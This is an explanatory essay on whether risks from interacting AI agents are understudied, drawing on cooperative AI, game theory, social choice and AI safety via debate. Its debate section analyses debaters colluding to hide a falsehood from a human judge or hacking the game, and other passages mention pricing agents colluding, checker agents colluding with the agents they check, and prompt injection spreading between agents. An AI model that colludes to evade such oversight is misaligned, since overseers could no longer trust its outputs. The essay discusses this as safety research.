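# Are the risks of interacting AI agents understudied? The case made by the cooperative AI and multi-agent risk agendas

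## What a multi-agent risk is, and what it means to call it understudied

A multi-agent risk is a harm that arises, or becomes much harder to prevent, because several AI systems interact. A few groups of such systems already trade financial assets or advise military commanders, and researchers disagree about whether these risks get enough study. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI research as a whole had paid too little attention to cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argued more narrowly that AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems, has neglected interactions between those systems. Some doubters reply that economists, game theorists and computer scientists have studied interacting agents for decades under other names. Others grant that the problems are real but think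 the work can wait until researchers know how to make a single AI system do what its user intends, or until better AI systems can help with it.

### Agents, principals and groups of agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals with some autonomy. A program that is told "get me to Lisbon by Friday" and then compares flights, picks one and pays for it fits this definition well, while one that translates a sentence on request hardly fits. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the traveller.

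A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact and adapt to one another. One person or company may run all of them, as when a company puts ten coding agents to work on the same program, or each may serve somebody different, as when a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's. The agents can also be copies of one model. Copying a model costs very little compared with training it, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of running copies, which is one reason to expect large groups of agents.

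Single-agent alignment is the task of making one AI system pursue what its principal intends. In a 2020 essay that rates areas of AI research by their value for preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, Critch observes that alignment work usually concerns one human and one AI system. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine beneath it, and cooperation a "horizontal" problem, between two or more principals whose wishes all count.

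The line between single-agent and multi-agent risks is not always clear. Hammond and colleagues exclude any danger that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions and deletes a customer's files is dangerous even if no other agent is involved. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists multi-agent dangers such as cascading failure, in which connected agents pass on one agent's error and enlarge it. Many cases fall in between. If the missing files cause four other agents to make errors, an analyst could blame the first agent's mistake or the connections between the five, and that choice affects any count of the research on multi-agent risk.

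### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and they sort interactions by how far the parties' interests agree.

In a common-interest setting, the parties want exactly the same outcomes. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and neither cares which side they keep to as long as they both keep left or both keep right. When agents with the same goal still fail to act together, the failure is called miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which tell drivers to pull right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair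 failed in 31 of 40. The size of the gap is not surprising, since the models were taught opposite rules, but the experiment shows that a mismatch can cause harm even when each model does what it was trained to do.

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests only partly overlap. Skippers who share a fishery all want the fish stock to survive, but each would also like to take more than their share while the others hold back. Most dealings between agents with different principals will probably be mixed-motive, because most dealings between people are.

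In a zero-sum setting, such as chess, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Such pure opposition is uncommon. Dafoe and colleagues point out that it is rare once there is a third player, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other. Even with two players, the overwhelming majority of games in a standard catalogue contain some common interest. The catalogue's 144 games cover every way in which two players with two options each can rank the outcomes.

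### Equilibrium, and outcomes that everyone could improve on

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which each party's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no party gains by changing its strategy alone. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair of strategies (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ available to the first player, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′ available to the second. In the road example, everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is the other. Both are equally good, and a newcomer can't tell from the definition which one is in force.

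The fishery is a harder case. It has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a textbook game, and the table applies Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs for that game to two boats. In each cell, the first number is skipper A's payoff and the second is skipper B's.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A overfishes | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by holding back and 1.5 by overfishing. If B overfishes, A gets −0.5 by holding back and 0 by overfishing. A does better by overfishing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is the cell in which both overfish and each gets 0. Each would get 1 if both held back.

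Economists call an outcome with this kind of missed opportunity Pareto-inferior, meaning that some other outcome would be better for at least one party and worse for none. The outcomes that can't be improved in this way make up the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off that frontier in a mixed-motive setting, which includes wars and lawsuits as well as empty fisheries. The outcome in which A overfishes while B holds back is on the frontier, since every alternative leaves A worse off, so this one-sided exploitation is unfair but doesn't count as conflict in their sense. Chess has no Pareto-inferior results, because any change that helps one player hurts the other.

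Their remaining kind of failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete, as when the pricing programs of rival shops settle on high prices.

This can happen even when no participant behaves badly. If each skipper were replaced by an AI agent that served him faithfully, the numbers in the table would not change. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern in groups of AI agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals deplete the reserve and reduce later service for the group. A tester who inspected any single withdrawal would find nothing wrong.

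### Four things "understudied" can mean

To call a subject understudied is to say that it gets too little research by some standard. People in this dispute use at least four standards, often without saying which.

In its simplest sense, "understudied" means that hardly anybody works on the subject. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, includes the claim that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent multi-agent failures full-time, though this figure is an expectation rather than a count. Testing such a claim would require counting researchers, papers or money, and the result would depend heavily on what is included. Hammond and colleagues concede that decentralised control and coordination have been "well-studied problems for decades". A count that includes this older literature will be much larger than one limited to work on the dangers of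 advanced AI agents, and both could be accurate.

A subject may also be called understudied because it gets a small share of safety research, whatever its absolute size. Showing this requires a total to compare against, ideally a sample of safety papers chosen without looking for multi-agent work and sorted by subject afterwards. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, comes close to this. Its rarest theme was "Individual safety does not establish collective safety", with six papers. But the review was tracing themes that connect the two communities, so the six papers show how rarely they meet on this subject, and safety researchers may well study it more often on their own. Even a reliable share would not settle whether the subject is understudied, since someone who thinks that controlling a single system is by far the harder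 problem could consider a 5% share generous.

That objection leads to a third standard, which is whether the work is in proportion to how likely and how severe the harm is. Critch uses something close to it. His scores for neglect measure how much technical progress an area has made relative to how much he thinks it needs, and he says they don't measure "buzz". This standard requires estimates of both the research and the harm, and the estimates of harm are the weak part. Hammond and colleagues write that finding out how likely and severe multi-agent risks are will itself require new methods of evaluation. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly says that current tests fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. He writes for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the 2025 report and funds research in the area, so he has an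 interest in the answer, though that doesn't make him wrong. By this standard, nobody can show that there is too little research without estimating the harm, and a lack of research makes that estimate hard to produce.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which participants give ratings, see the group's answers and rate again. One anonymous participant, commenting on the responsibility of AI infrastructure providers, feared that people would lose track of "millions of autonomous AI agents" while becoming too dependent on them to switch them off. Another comment in the study treats multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in their own right. If that is correct, asking how severe multi-agent risk is may be the wrong question, because much of the damage would appear under other headings, such as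 cyberattacks.

The last standard is how much work would happen in the future without extra funding. It matters most to a funder who wants to make a difference. Judging it requires evidence about incentives and plans, such as who loses money when the harm occurs and what companies and governments already intend to pay for. Critch argues that robustness, the ability of an AI system to keep working when conditions change, will never be neglected, because technology companies can't sell products without it. He expects harms that several parties cause together to stay neglected, because it is easier to punish harm legally when one party is responsible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* applies the same kind of reasoning to accumulation risk, the chance that many insured agents fail at once. Everyone would benefit from good models of this risk, but no single firm has enough reason to pay for them.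 The paper proposes that insurers step in. If they do, the case for outside money weakens, even if there are still few researchers when the insurers start.

A subject can be understudied by one standard and well studied by another. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety and 30 of them study restaurant-booking agents that hold tables for each other's customers until nobody can get a seat. Thirty people is few, and 3% is a small share. But the worst result is a spoiled evening, so the subject gets plenty of work relative to the harm. A funder's money would also add almost nothing, because the restaurants lose money on every empty table and have already agreed to hire 40 more researchers. Now suppose that the agents book hospital beds and that no hospital has a research budget. The number of researchers, their share of the field and a tally of papers would all be the same, but the harm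 is grave and nobody else is about to fund the work.

Critch judged the neglect of human-robot interaction, the study of how people and machines work together, by two standards. He described the field as established and vibrant, but also as "very neglected compared to where I want to see it". On size alone he would have scored its neglect in 2020 at 3 out of 10, but he gave it a 4 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it. The difference is small and he calls all his scores entirely subjective, but he is unusually open about having switched standards.

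He scored the neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together by trial and error, at 5 in 2015 and 4 in 2020, and forecast 0 by 2030. In the same essay he writes that most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades comes from the complexity of multi-agent systems. These views are consistent because he expected the field's results mainly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which is why he rated its help in preventing catastrophe at only 2 out of 10.

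## Three kinds of work that are all called multi-agent safety

Researchers call at least three kinds of work "multi-agent safety". Some study multi-agent risk, as Hammond and colleagues do. Others study multi-principal alignment, the problem of making an AI system serve several people whose wishes differ. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that voting theory can help. Still others develop multi-agent alignment techniques, which use several AI systems to train or check one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a well-known example, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

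Success in one kind of work may not help with the others. A reliable form of debate would help a developer trust a single system's answers, but it wouldn't keep two companies' agents from rejecting a deal that both companies wanted.

| | Multi-agent risk | Multi-principal alignment | Multi-agent alignment techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Several, which adapt to one another | Usually one | Several, often copies of one model |
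| Principals | One or several | Several, with differing wishes | Usually one, the developer |
| Failure feared | Miscoordination, conflict or collusion | The system serves some of its users at the expense of others, or follows a "group wish" that nobody holds | A system misleads people who can't check its answers |
| Example of a method | Testing agents in simulated groups | Explicit rules for combining people's preferences | Debate |
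| Representative work | Hammond and colleagues | Conitzer and colleagues | Irving and colleagues |

### One human or many, one AI system or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, sort problems by how many people and how many AI systems take part. Their subject is human extinction, but the scheme works for smaller harms too. They describe the relationship as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems, and they always give the number of humans first:

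- Single/single: one person delegates to one system, as when a traveller asks an agent to book a flight.
- Single/multi: one person or company delegates to several systems, such as a fleet of warehouse robots.
- Multi/single: several people delegate to one system, such as the residents of a block of flats who share a program that controls the heating.
- Multi/multi: several people delegate to several systems, as when shoppers' agents buy from the agents of many shops.

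A "single" human can be a whole institution if its members agree enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds. If a company's directors disagree about what their trading system should do, the case changes from single/single to multi/single even if the software stays the same. Critch and Krueger expect single/single cases to commonly gain more humans or AI systems once somebody knows how to delegate safely to one powerful system. The system's creators may disagree about its use or sell copies of it, outsiders may demand a share of control, and rival laboratories may build their own versions.

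The scheme cleanly separates multi-principal alignment, the multi/single case, from multi-agent risk, which can arise wherever there are several AI systems. It is less helpful with debate. A developer who trains two debaters is one principal with two agents, so debate counts as single/multi, and sorting research by the number of agents would group it with the warehouse robots. But the developer ultimately wants one trustworthy system, which is a single/single problem.

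Critch and Krueger preferred the word "delegation" partly because "alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are several parties. A group of AI systems could be called aligned if each one serves its own principal, or if the group as a whole does what people want.

### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues classify the same problems by whose preferences have priority. In a vertical problem, such as getting an email assistant to serve its user, the user's preferences determine what should happen, and the task is to make the assistant share them. If that works, the user and the assistant have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues regard as an edge case among cooperation problems. If it doesn't, researchers turn to control methods, which let the user's preferences prevail anyway.

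In a horizontal problem, no one party's wishes decide the outcome, so the parties have to bargain, decide whether to believe each other and find ways to make their promises binding. Dafoe and colleagues think that alignment researchers give these subjects relatively low priority.

They also place alignment largely outside their field. Alignment researchers try to shape what a machine prefers, while Dafoe and colleagues take the parties' preferences as given and look for outcomes that improve their joint welfare. Good vertical relationships between people and their agents don't guarantee good horizontal relationships between the agents. Even if every skipper in the fishery described earlier had a perfectly loyal agent, the boats would still take too many fish.

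Multi-principal alignment involves both horizontal and vertical problems. Residents who share a heating program disagree among themselves, which is a horizontal problem, and they need the program to carry out whatever they settle on, which is a vertical one. Debate is vertical, because only the judge's wishes count, not any preferences the debaters may have.

### A scope rule that leaves alignment out

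Hammond and colleagues exclude from their scope any danger that a single AI system could cause in essentially the same way. They state that this rule removes the problem of alignment from their subject, but they don't mean that alignment is unimportant.

The rule excludes the agent that misread its instructions and deleted a customer's files, because it could have done so with no other agents around. The rule would include a case in which the agents of a pharmacy, an employer and an insurer each held one harmless detail about the same woman and worked out her illness by trading details, because none of them knew enough to reveal it alone.

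The word "essentially" leaves room for argument. A malicious web page can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. If that agent passes the instructions on to others, a sceptic could say that each was compromised by the same familiar attack. Hammond and colleagues count attacks that spread this way as multi-agent risks, which seems right, since a defence that protects 99 agents in 100 may be adequate for isolated agents and useless for a densely connected group.

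The rule also splits the research on safety techniques. Hammond and colleagues observe that more and more proposals for safer AI are "implicitly multi-agent", citing debate as an example. But they set aside nearly all the benefits of multi-agent systems, including new ways to solve single-agent problems, so a proposal for debate falls outside their subject. A demonstration that debaters collude would be included, because they list collusion in adversarial safety schemes among the implications of their work. Any count of the research therefore depends on where the counter draws the line.

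### Three users and no best answer

Suppose Ana, Bruno and Clara inherit a cottage and share an AI agent that manages it. They tell the agent to do what the owners want. It can sell the cottage, rent it out or keep it for the family.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sell | Rent out | Keep |
| Bruno | Rent out | Keep | Sell |
| Clara | Keep | Sell | Rent out |

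Each of these rankings is reasonable. Ana wants the money, Bruno would like an income but can't bear to lose the place, and Clara would rather sell it than have strangers in it. The agent compares the options two at a time. Ana and Clara prefer selling to renting, Ana and Bruno prefer renting to keeping, and Bruno and Clara prefer keeping to selling. Whatever the agent does, two of its three principals would have preferred the same alternative.

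The agent could hold the votes one after another, but then the order decides the result. Selling beats renting, renting beats keeping, and keeping beats selling, so the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the agent starts with selling against renting, for example, selling wins and then loses to keeping. An agent that chooses the order therefore also chooses the outcome, while appearing to obey everybody. A more obedient agent wouldn't help, because the owners' combined preferences don't single out any option.

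Conitzer and colleagues give a larger example in which three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner. Of 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choice, and A wins. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, here A's over B, and B wins.

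The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever choice of rule removes the difficulty altogether. Suppose there are at least three options and a method must satisfy four demands:

- It works for whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- It ranks X above Y whenever everybody does.
- It ranks X against Y using only people's preferences between those two.

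Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfies all four demands. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to relax the last demand and let people's views on other options affect the comparison.

The theorem doesn't show how often real users will disagree in this way. An agent also still has duties when no option is best. For example, all three owners would object if the agent let the cottage burn down. Critch and Krueger point out that people with different values may still agree that many outcomes are worse than the present one, which makes "misaligned" easier to define than "aligned" when there are many stakeholders.

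Disagreement between users already matters in ordinary AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to turn those comparisons into scores, and then they train the first model to earn high scores. The method assumes that, apart from noise, everyone's comparisons reflect one true scoring. When people really disagree, the scoring model blends their views in a way nobody chose.

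Some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which can work badly when some options are near-copies of each other. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler rule, under which the option with the most first-place votes wins. If 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if somebody lists its two floors as separate options, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, so the problem could be common in training.

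One proposal is to add an open voting step. Several people would rank the same answers, and the developer would combine the rankings by a stated rule before training the model. The rule also affects whether people have reason to be honest. Suppose an evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to give it 6. If the developer takes the average, she can report 0 and pull the result from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

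In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues wrote that little work had yet connected the computational study of voting to the alignment of modern AI. There have since been enough results for a survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), which covers proofs that alignment methods violate desirable properties of voting rules under certain conditions. The gap has at least begun to close, but we can infer little from this about research on multi-agent risk.

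Building one shared AI system makes multi-principal alignment harder to avoid, while building several separate systems makes multi-agent risk harder to avoid. A developer can avoid a vote among users by building a separate system for each group, but Conitzer and colleagues warn that these systems may then have to deal with one another and come into conflict. They suggest avoiding several AIs with competing goals if possible. Critch and Krueger make a related point about shared control. If companies and governments could easily steer one powerful system together, they would have less reason to race each other to build their own.

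### Debate, and why the debaters must not cooperate

Irving and colleagues wanted to solve a single-agent problem. People can train an AI system by approving its good answers only while they can tell which answers are good. If a flaw is too subtle for them to notice, a second AI system might point it out. In the simplest version of debate:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the answers may be identical.
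3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater wins and the other loses, and training teaches each of them to win as often as it can.

In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not every argument about Alaska and Bali.

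A short exchange can settle a question that the judge could not answer alone. For example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob cannot win.

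Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues present this as a claim that experiments must test. They began with images of handwritten digits and trained a program to judge each image from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its claim during the game. The experiment offers only weak evidence about verbal arguments before a human judge, because the debaters could reveal only real pixels and the judge was a program.

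Debate fails if the debaters cooperate. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that both debaters give the same false answer. If neither exposes it, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected reward is ½. A debater that exposes the falsehood wins and gets 1, so each has a reason to expose it. But if both debaters want the judge to accept the falsehood for some other reason, and this is worth v to each of them, then staying silent is worth ½ + v, and neither will expose it if v is greater than ½. The developer sets the reward for winning but can't directly observe v.

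Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would probably make things worse. The developer has no independent test of honesty, so two debaters could earn the joint reward by telling consistent lies. Irving and colleagues also worried that a debater might hack the software so that both sides win forever, although the other debater could win by reporting the attempt.

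Irving and colleagues plan to train copies of one model to debate each other, which keeps the two sides equally strong but may also make them more likely to share an unwanted aim. To make near-perfect play easier to learn, they suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations. This would also make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. But it would not protect against a shared aim unless the debater that discovers the lie is still trying to win. The collusion that Hammond and colleagues fear between agents in the outside world could therefore also defeat a technique for aligning one agent.

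Debate has its own line of research, much of it about other weaknesses. In the original scheme, the computation an honest debater needed could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which an honest debater can win with far less computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Irving and colleagues had worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and researchers were still examining judges' biases in *AI Safety via Debate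 is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

### Many copies, and agents that bargain

If one company runs a thousand copies of a model, the case is single/multi, with one principal and many agents. It becomes a multi-principal alignment problem if the company's managers disagree or each copy serves a different customer.

Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when each has fast, dense connections inside it and much thinner connections to the rest. By this test, a thousand copies of the same AI that run independently and exchange messages are separate systems. Critch and Krueger also warn against treating such a group as a single agent, because that hides the work of dividing tasks among its members.

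Whether the copies pose a multi-agent risk depends on how the harm comes about. If all thousand make the same mistake on different customers' tax returns, that is a single-agent failure repeated a thousand times. If all thousand manage investments and sell the same shares at the same moment, their sales can push the price down and trigger more sales. One small investor making the same mistake would barely move the market, so this case passes the scope rule even though the copies share one flaw. If the company sets 500 copies to check the work of the other 500, it is using a multi-agent alignment technique, and the checkers might collude with the copies they check.

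Bargaining between two firms' agents is a multi/multi case and a clear example of horizontal coordination. Suppose a seller will accept anything above €60 for a part and a buyer will pay anything below €80. A sale at €70 would leave each €10 better off. If each agent holds out for nearly all of the €20 gain and the talks collapse, both firms miss out, even though each agent pursued its own firm's interest. This failure is a multi-agent risk, and better single-agent alignment might not prevent it. If the firms are rivals and their agents agree to charge the public more, the failure is collusion instead.

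The same negotiation becomes a multi-principal alignment problem if the two firms replace their agents with one AI mediator that sets the price. The mediator has two principals and no other agent to come into conflict or collude with. It still has to choose a price between €60 and €80, and each euro it adds to the price goes from the buyer to the seller.

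## The 2020 claim that AI research neglects cooperation

By the end of 2020, AI programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and two-player poker. In December of that year, Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, argued that researchers had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems. They wanted the field to work on social intelligence too, by which they meant the ability of groups to cooperate.

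Dafoe and colleagues use "cooperation" for anything that helps people, machines or organisations improve their joint welfare. Translation software counts because it lets two people who share no language do business. The subject is therefore much wider than multi-agent risk. It also isn't new, as they trace computer models of interacting agents back to the 1970s.

Dafoe and colleagues make two complaints. The first is that machine learning researchers had spent too much effort on games that leave no room for cooperation. The second is that AI researchers who did study cooperation lacked a shared vocabulary and had too little contact with the economists, biologists and political scientists who also study it. The paper supports the first complaint with numbers, but its case for the second is a bet that new conversations between these groups will be productive.

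### What a car needs in traffic

The agenda groups the skills needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Its main example is a self-driving car, and it uses a few simple games to show why one skill can't always replace another.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, often from what they believe and want. A self-driving car has to judge whether a hurrying pedestrian looking at her phone has noticed it. Poor understanding can spoil a project even when nobody's interests conflict much. Suppose two researchers, Rosa and Carl, each choose between problem C and problem D. Carl prefers C whatever Rosa does, while Rosa only wants to work on the same problem as Carl. With the agenda's payoffs, she gets 1 if they match, 0 if she picks D alone and −0.1 if she picks C alone. She therefore picks D if she thinks the probability that Carl will pick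 D is above about 0.48. But Carl picks C, so both lose out. Rosa would have avoided this if she had known what he wanted.

Communication helps when the parties know each other's wishes but still have to settle on one plan. A self-driving car may need to interpret a police officer's wave, or warn the cars behind it about debris. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting hare, and −1.2 for hunting the stag alone. Even when both know these payoffs, hunting the stag is worthwhile for a hunter only if she thinks the other is more than about 55% likely to join in. If one says she will hunt the stag and the other believes her, her own best move is to hunt it.

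Talk is less useful when each side could gain by misleading the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both can announce that they will go straight, and both can pretend not to hear. Commitment is the ability to make such statements binding. If one driver visibly can't turn the wheel, the other gets 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so they swerve. A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary traffic, where a driver might open a gap for another who needs to cross several lanes, but only if they can rely on the other driver to keep moving.

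In the fishery described earlier, each skipper does better by overfishing, whatever the other does. Neither understanding nor talk changes that, but a binding conditional promise would. If A could commit to holding back if and only if B does, B would get 1 for holding back and 0 for overfishing.

Institutions are the rules and norms that make such promises hold. For cars, they might include a congestion charge, or a navigation app that shortens journeys overall and that each driver has reason to follow. Sometimes repeated interaction is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the skippers fish every season, and if one overfishes, the other will overfish in every later season. A skipper who always holds back gets 1 a season, while one who overfishes gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. If each values next season's payoff at δ times this season's, holding back is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1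 − δ), which is at least 1.5 when δ is at least ⅓. Skippers who are at least this patient can avoid overfishing without a court or a coastguard, provided that each can see what the other catches.

### Counting citations

Dafoe and colleagues used citation counts to show that machine learning had leaned towards games of pure conflict. They sorted multi-agent papers into common-interest, mixed-motive and conflicting-interest work using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", then counted how often each field cited each type. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations of multi-agent papers went to conflicting-interest work, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

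The 2020 paper calls its keywords a "rough proxy", and its count is hard to check because it gives no sample size, database or period. Citations may also exaggerate the interest in conflict. A researcher who builds cooperative robots might cite DeepMind's Go program for its learning method, and the citation would count as attention to a zero-sum game.

Even taken at face value, the figures support a narrower claim than "AI research neglects cooperation". Between 85% and 90% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning went to something other than pure conflict, although the agenda does not break that share down. The citations of other multi-agent researchers, many of whom also work in AI, were much closer to the economists' pattern. The count therefore shows that one branch of AI gave conflict several times as much attention as neighbouring fields did. That branch was also producing the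 most celebrated systems, which is a fair reason to care about its focus on conflict.

The count measures which games people study, which is weak evidence of how much they study safety. A paper on two robots that learn to stack shelves together is common-interest work, though it may have nothing to do with preventing harm. A paper in which one AI system attacks a computer network and another defends it is conflicting-interest work, but it bears directly on safety. If every chess researcher switched to shelf-stacking, the imbalance would shrink, but multi-agent risk would get no more study.

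The agenda also appeals to the catalogue of 144 two-player games, few of which are games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is also "relatively rare" in the real world. That needs separate evidence, because the catalogue lists each possible pattern of preferences once, while real life may repeat a few of them constantly. But the belief is plausible, and others shared it. In MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, Iyad Rahwan, whose team used games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma to test how algorithms could learn to work with people, said that most human interaction isn't zero-sum and called this a "blind spot" for ambitious AI projects.

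### Why researchers began with zero-sum games

Dafoe and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for the imbalance, which is that two-player zero-sum games are unusually easy to solve. Suppose the first player gets aᵢⱼ, and the second loses the same amount, when they choose options i and j. The first player can choose each option i with probability xᵢ and look for the largest payoff v that she can guarantee herself on average:

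maximise v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every option j, with each xᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1.

This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The answer is also her part of a Nash equilibrium, and it protects her against any opponent, including a foolish or malicious one. If the game has several equilibria, she doesn't need to know which one her opponent has in mind, because any of her equilibrium strategies works with any of his.

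Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy. A program that learns to drive among copies of itself may therefore not do well among strangers, whereas a program that learns chess by playing against copies of itself should. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with people who inched forward at intersections.

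This explanation makes the neglect easier to believe, since researchers had a reason to put off the harder games. It also makes the neglect look less wasteful, because counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for poker, later improved results in mixed-motive games.

The imbalance was already shrinking in 2020. Dafoe and colleagues write that research on several learning agents "seems to be naturally reorienting" towards common-interest games, such as Hanabi, a card game that the players win or lose together, and Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen. They also see growth in mixed-motive work, such as studies of alliances and simulated tax policy. These trends are evidence against the claim of neglect for a funder who asks what would happen without extra money. The evidence is weaker for mixed-motive games, where problems of trust and commitment arise, than for games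 in which everyone is on the same team.

### The case for starting early

Dafoe and colleagues think that, other things being equal, researchers should study cooperation early, before society settles into arrangements that nobody would have chosen. Groups cooperate through vocabularies, norms and protocols that they inherit, and a poor one can be hard to replace once everyone uses it. Dafoe and colleagues therefore want the AI systems that people deploy now to be "forward compatible with future advances in cooperation". This argument about timing does not depend on the citation count.

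Suppose the first shopping agents can exchange only take-it-or-leave-it offers. Years later, somebody designs a protocol for conditional offers, so that a buyer's agent can propose to pay in advance if the shop accepts returns. Shops and buyers would all be better off if they switched together, but a shop that switches alone can no longer communicate with its customers' agents, so the old protocol survives.

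This is a good reason to do some work before a protocol spreads, but it doesn't establish how much. The words "other things being equal" set aside the obvious objection that people who start early know less about the agents they are designing for. An early standard could itself become the one everybody later regrets. The agenda gives no example of an AI protocol that had already locked in, which is unsurprising because few autonomous agents dealt with one another at the time.

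### The downsides the agenda admits

Better cooperation within a group can hurt people outside it. Cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on the dark web make it easier for criminals to trade, and firms' pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without communicating. Many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion. An agent that knows what another party wants may also know what that party fears, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

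Researchers can't simply teach AI systems cooperative skills and leave out coercive ones, because coercion often supports cooperation. Contracts, for example, work partly because people expect a penalty for breaking them. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within them.

Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make people better off overall. Cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, and the researchers expect this benefit to outweigh the harm to outsiders in many cases. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons stay about level. History seems to them to support the hypothesis, since larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have often done better than smaller, rivalrous ones.

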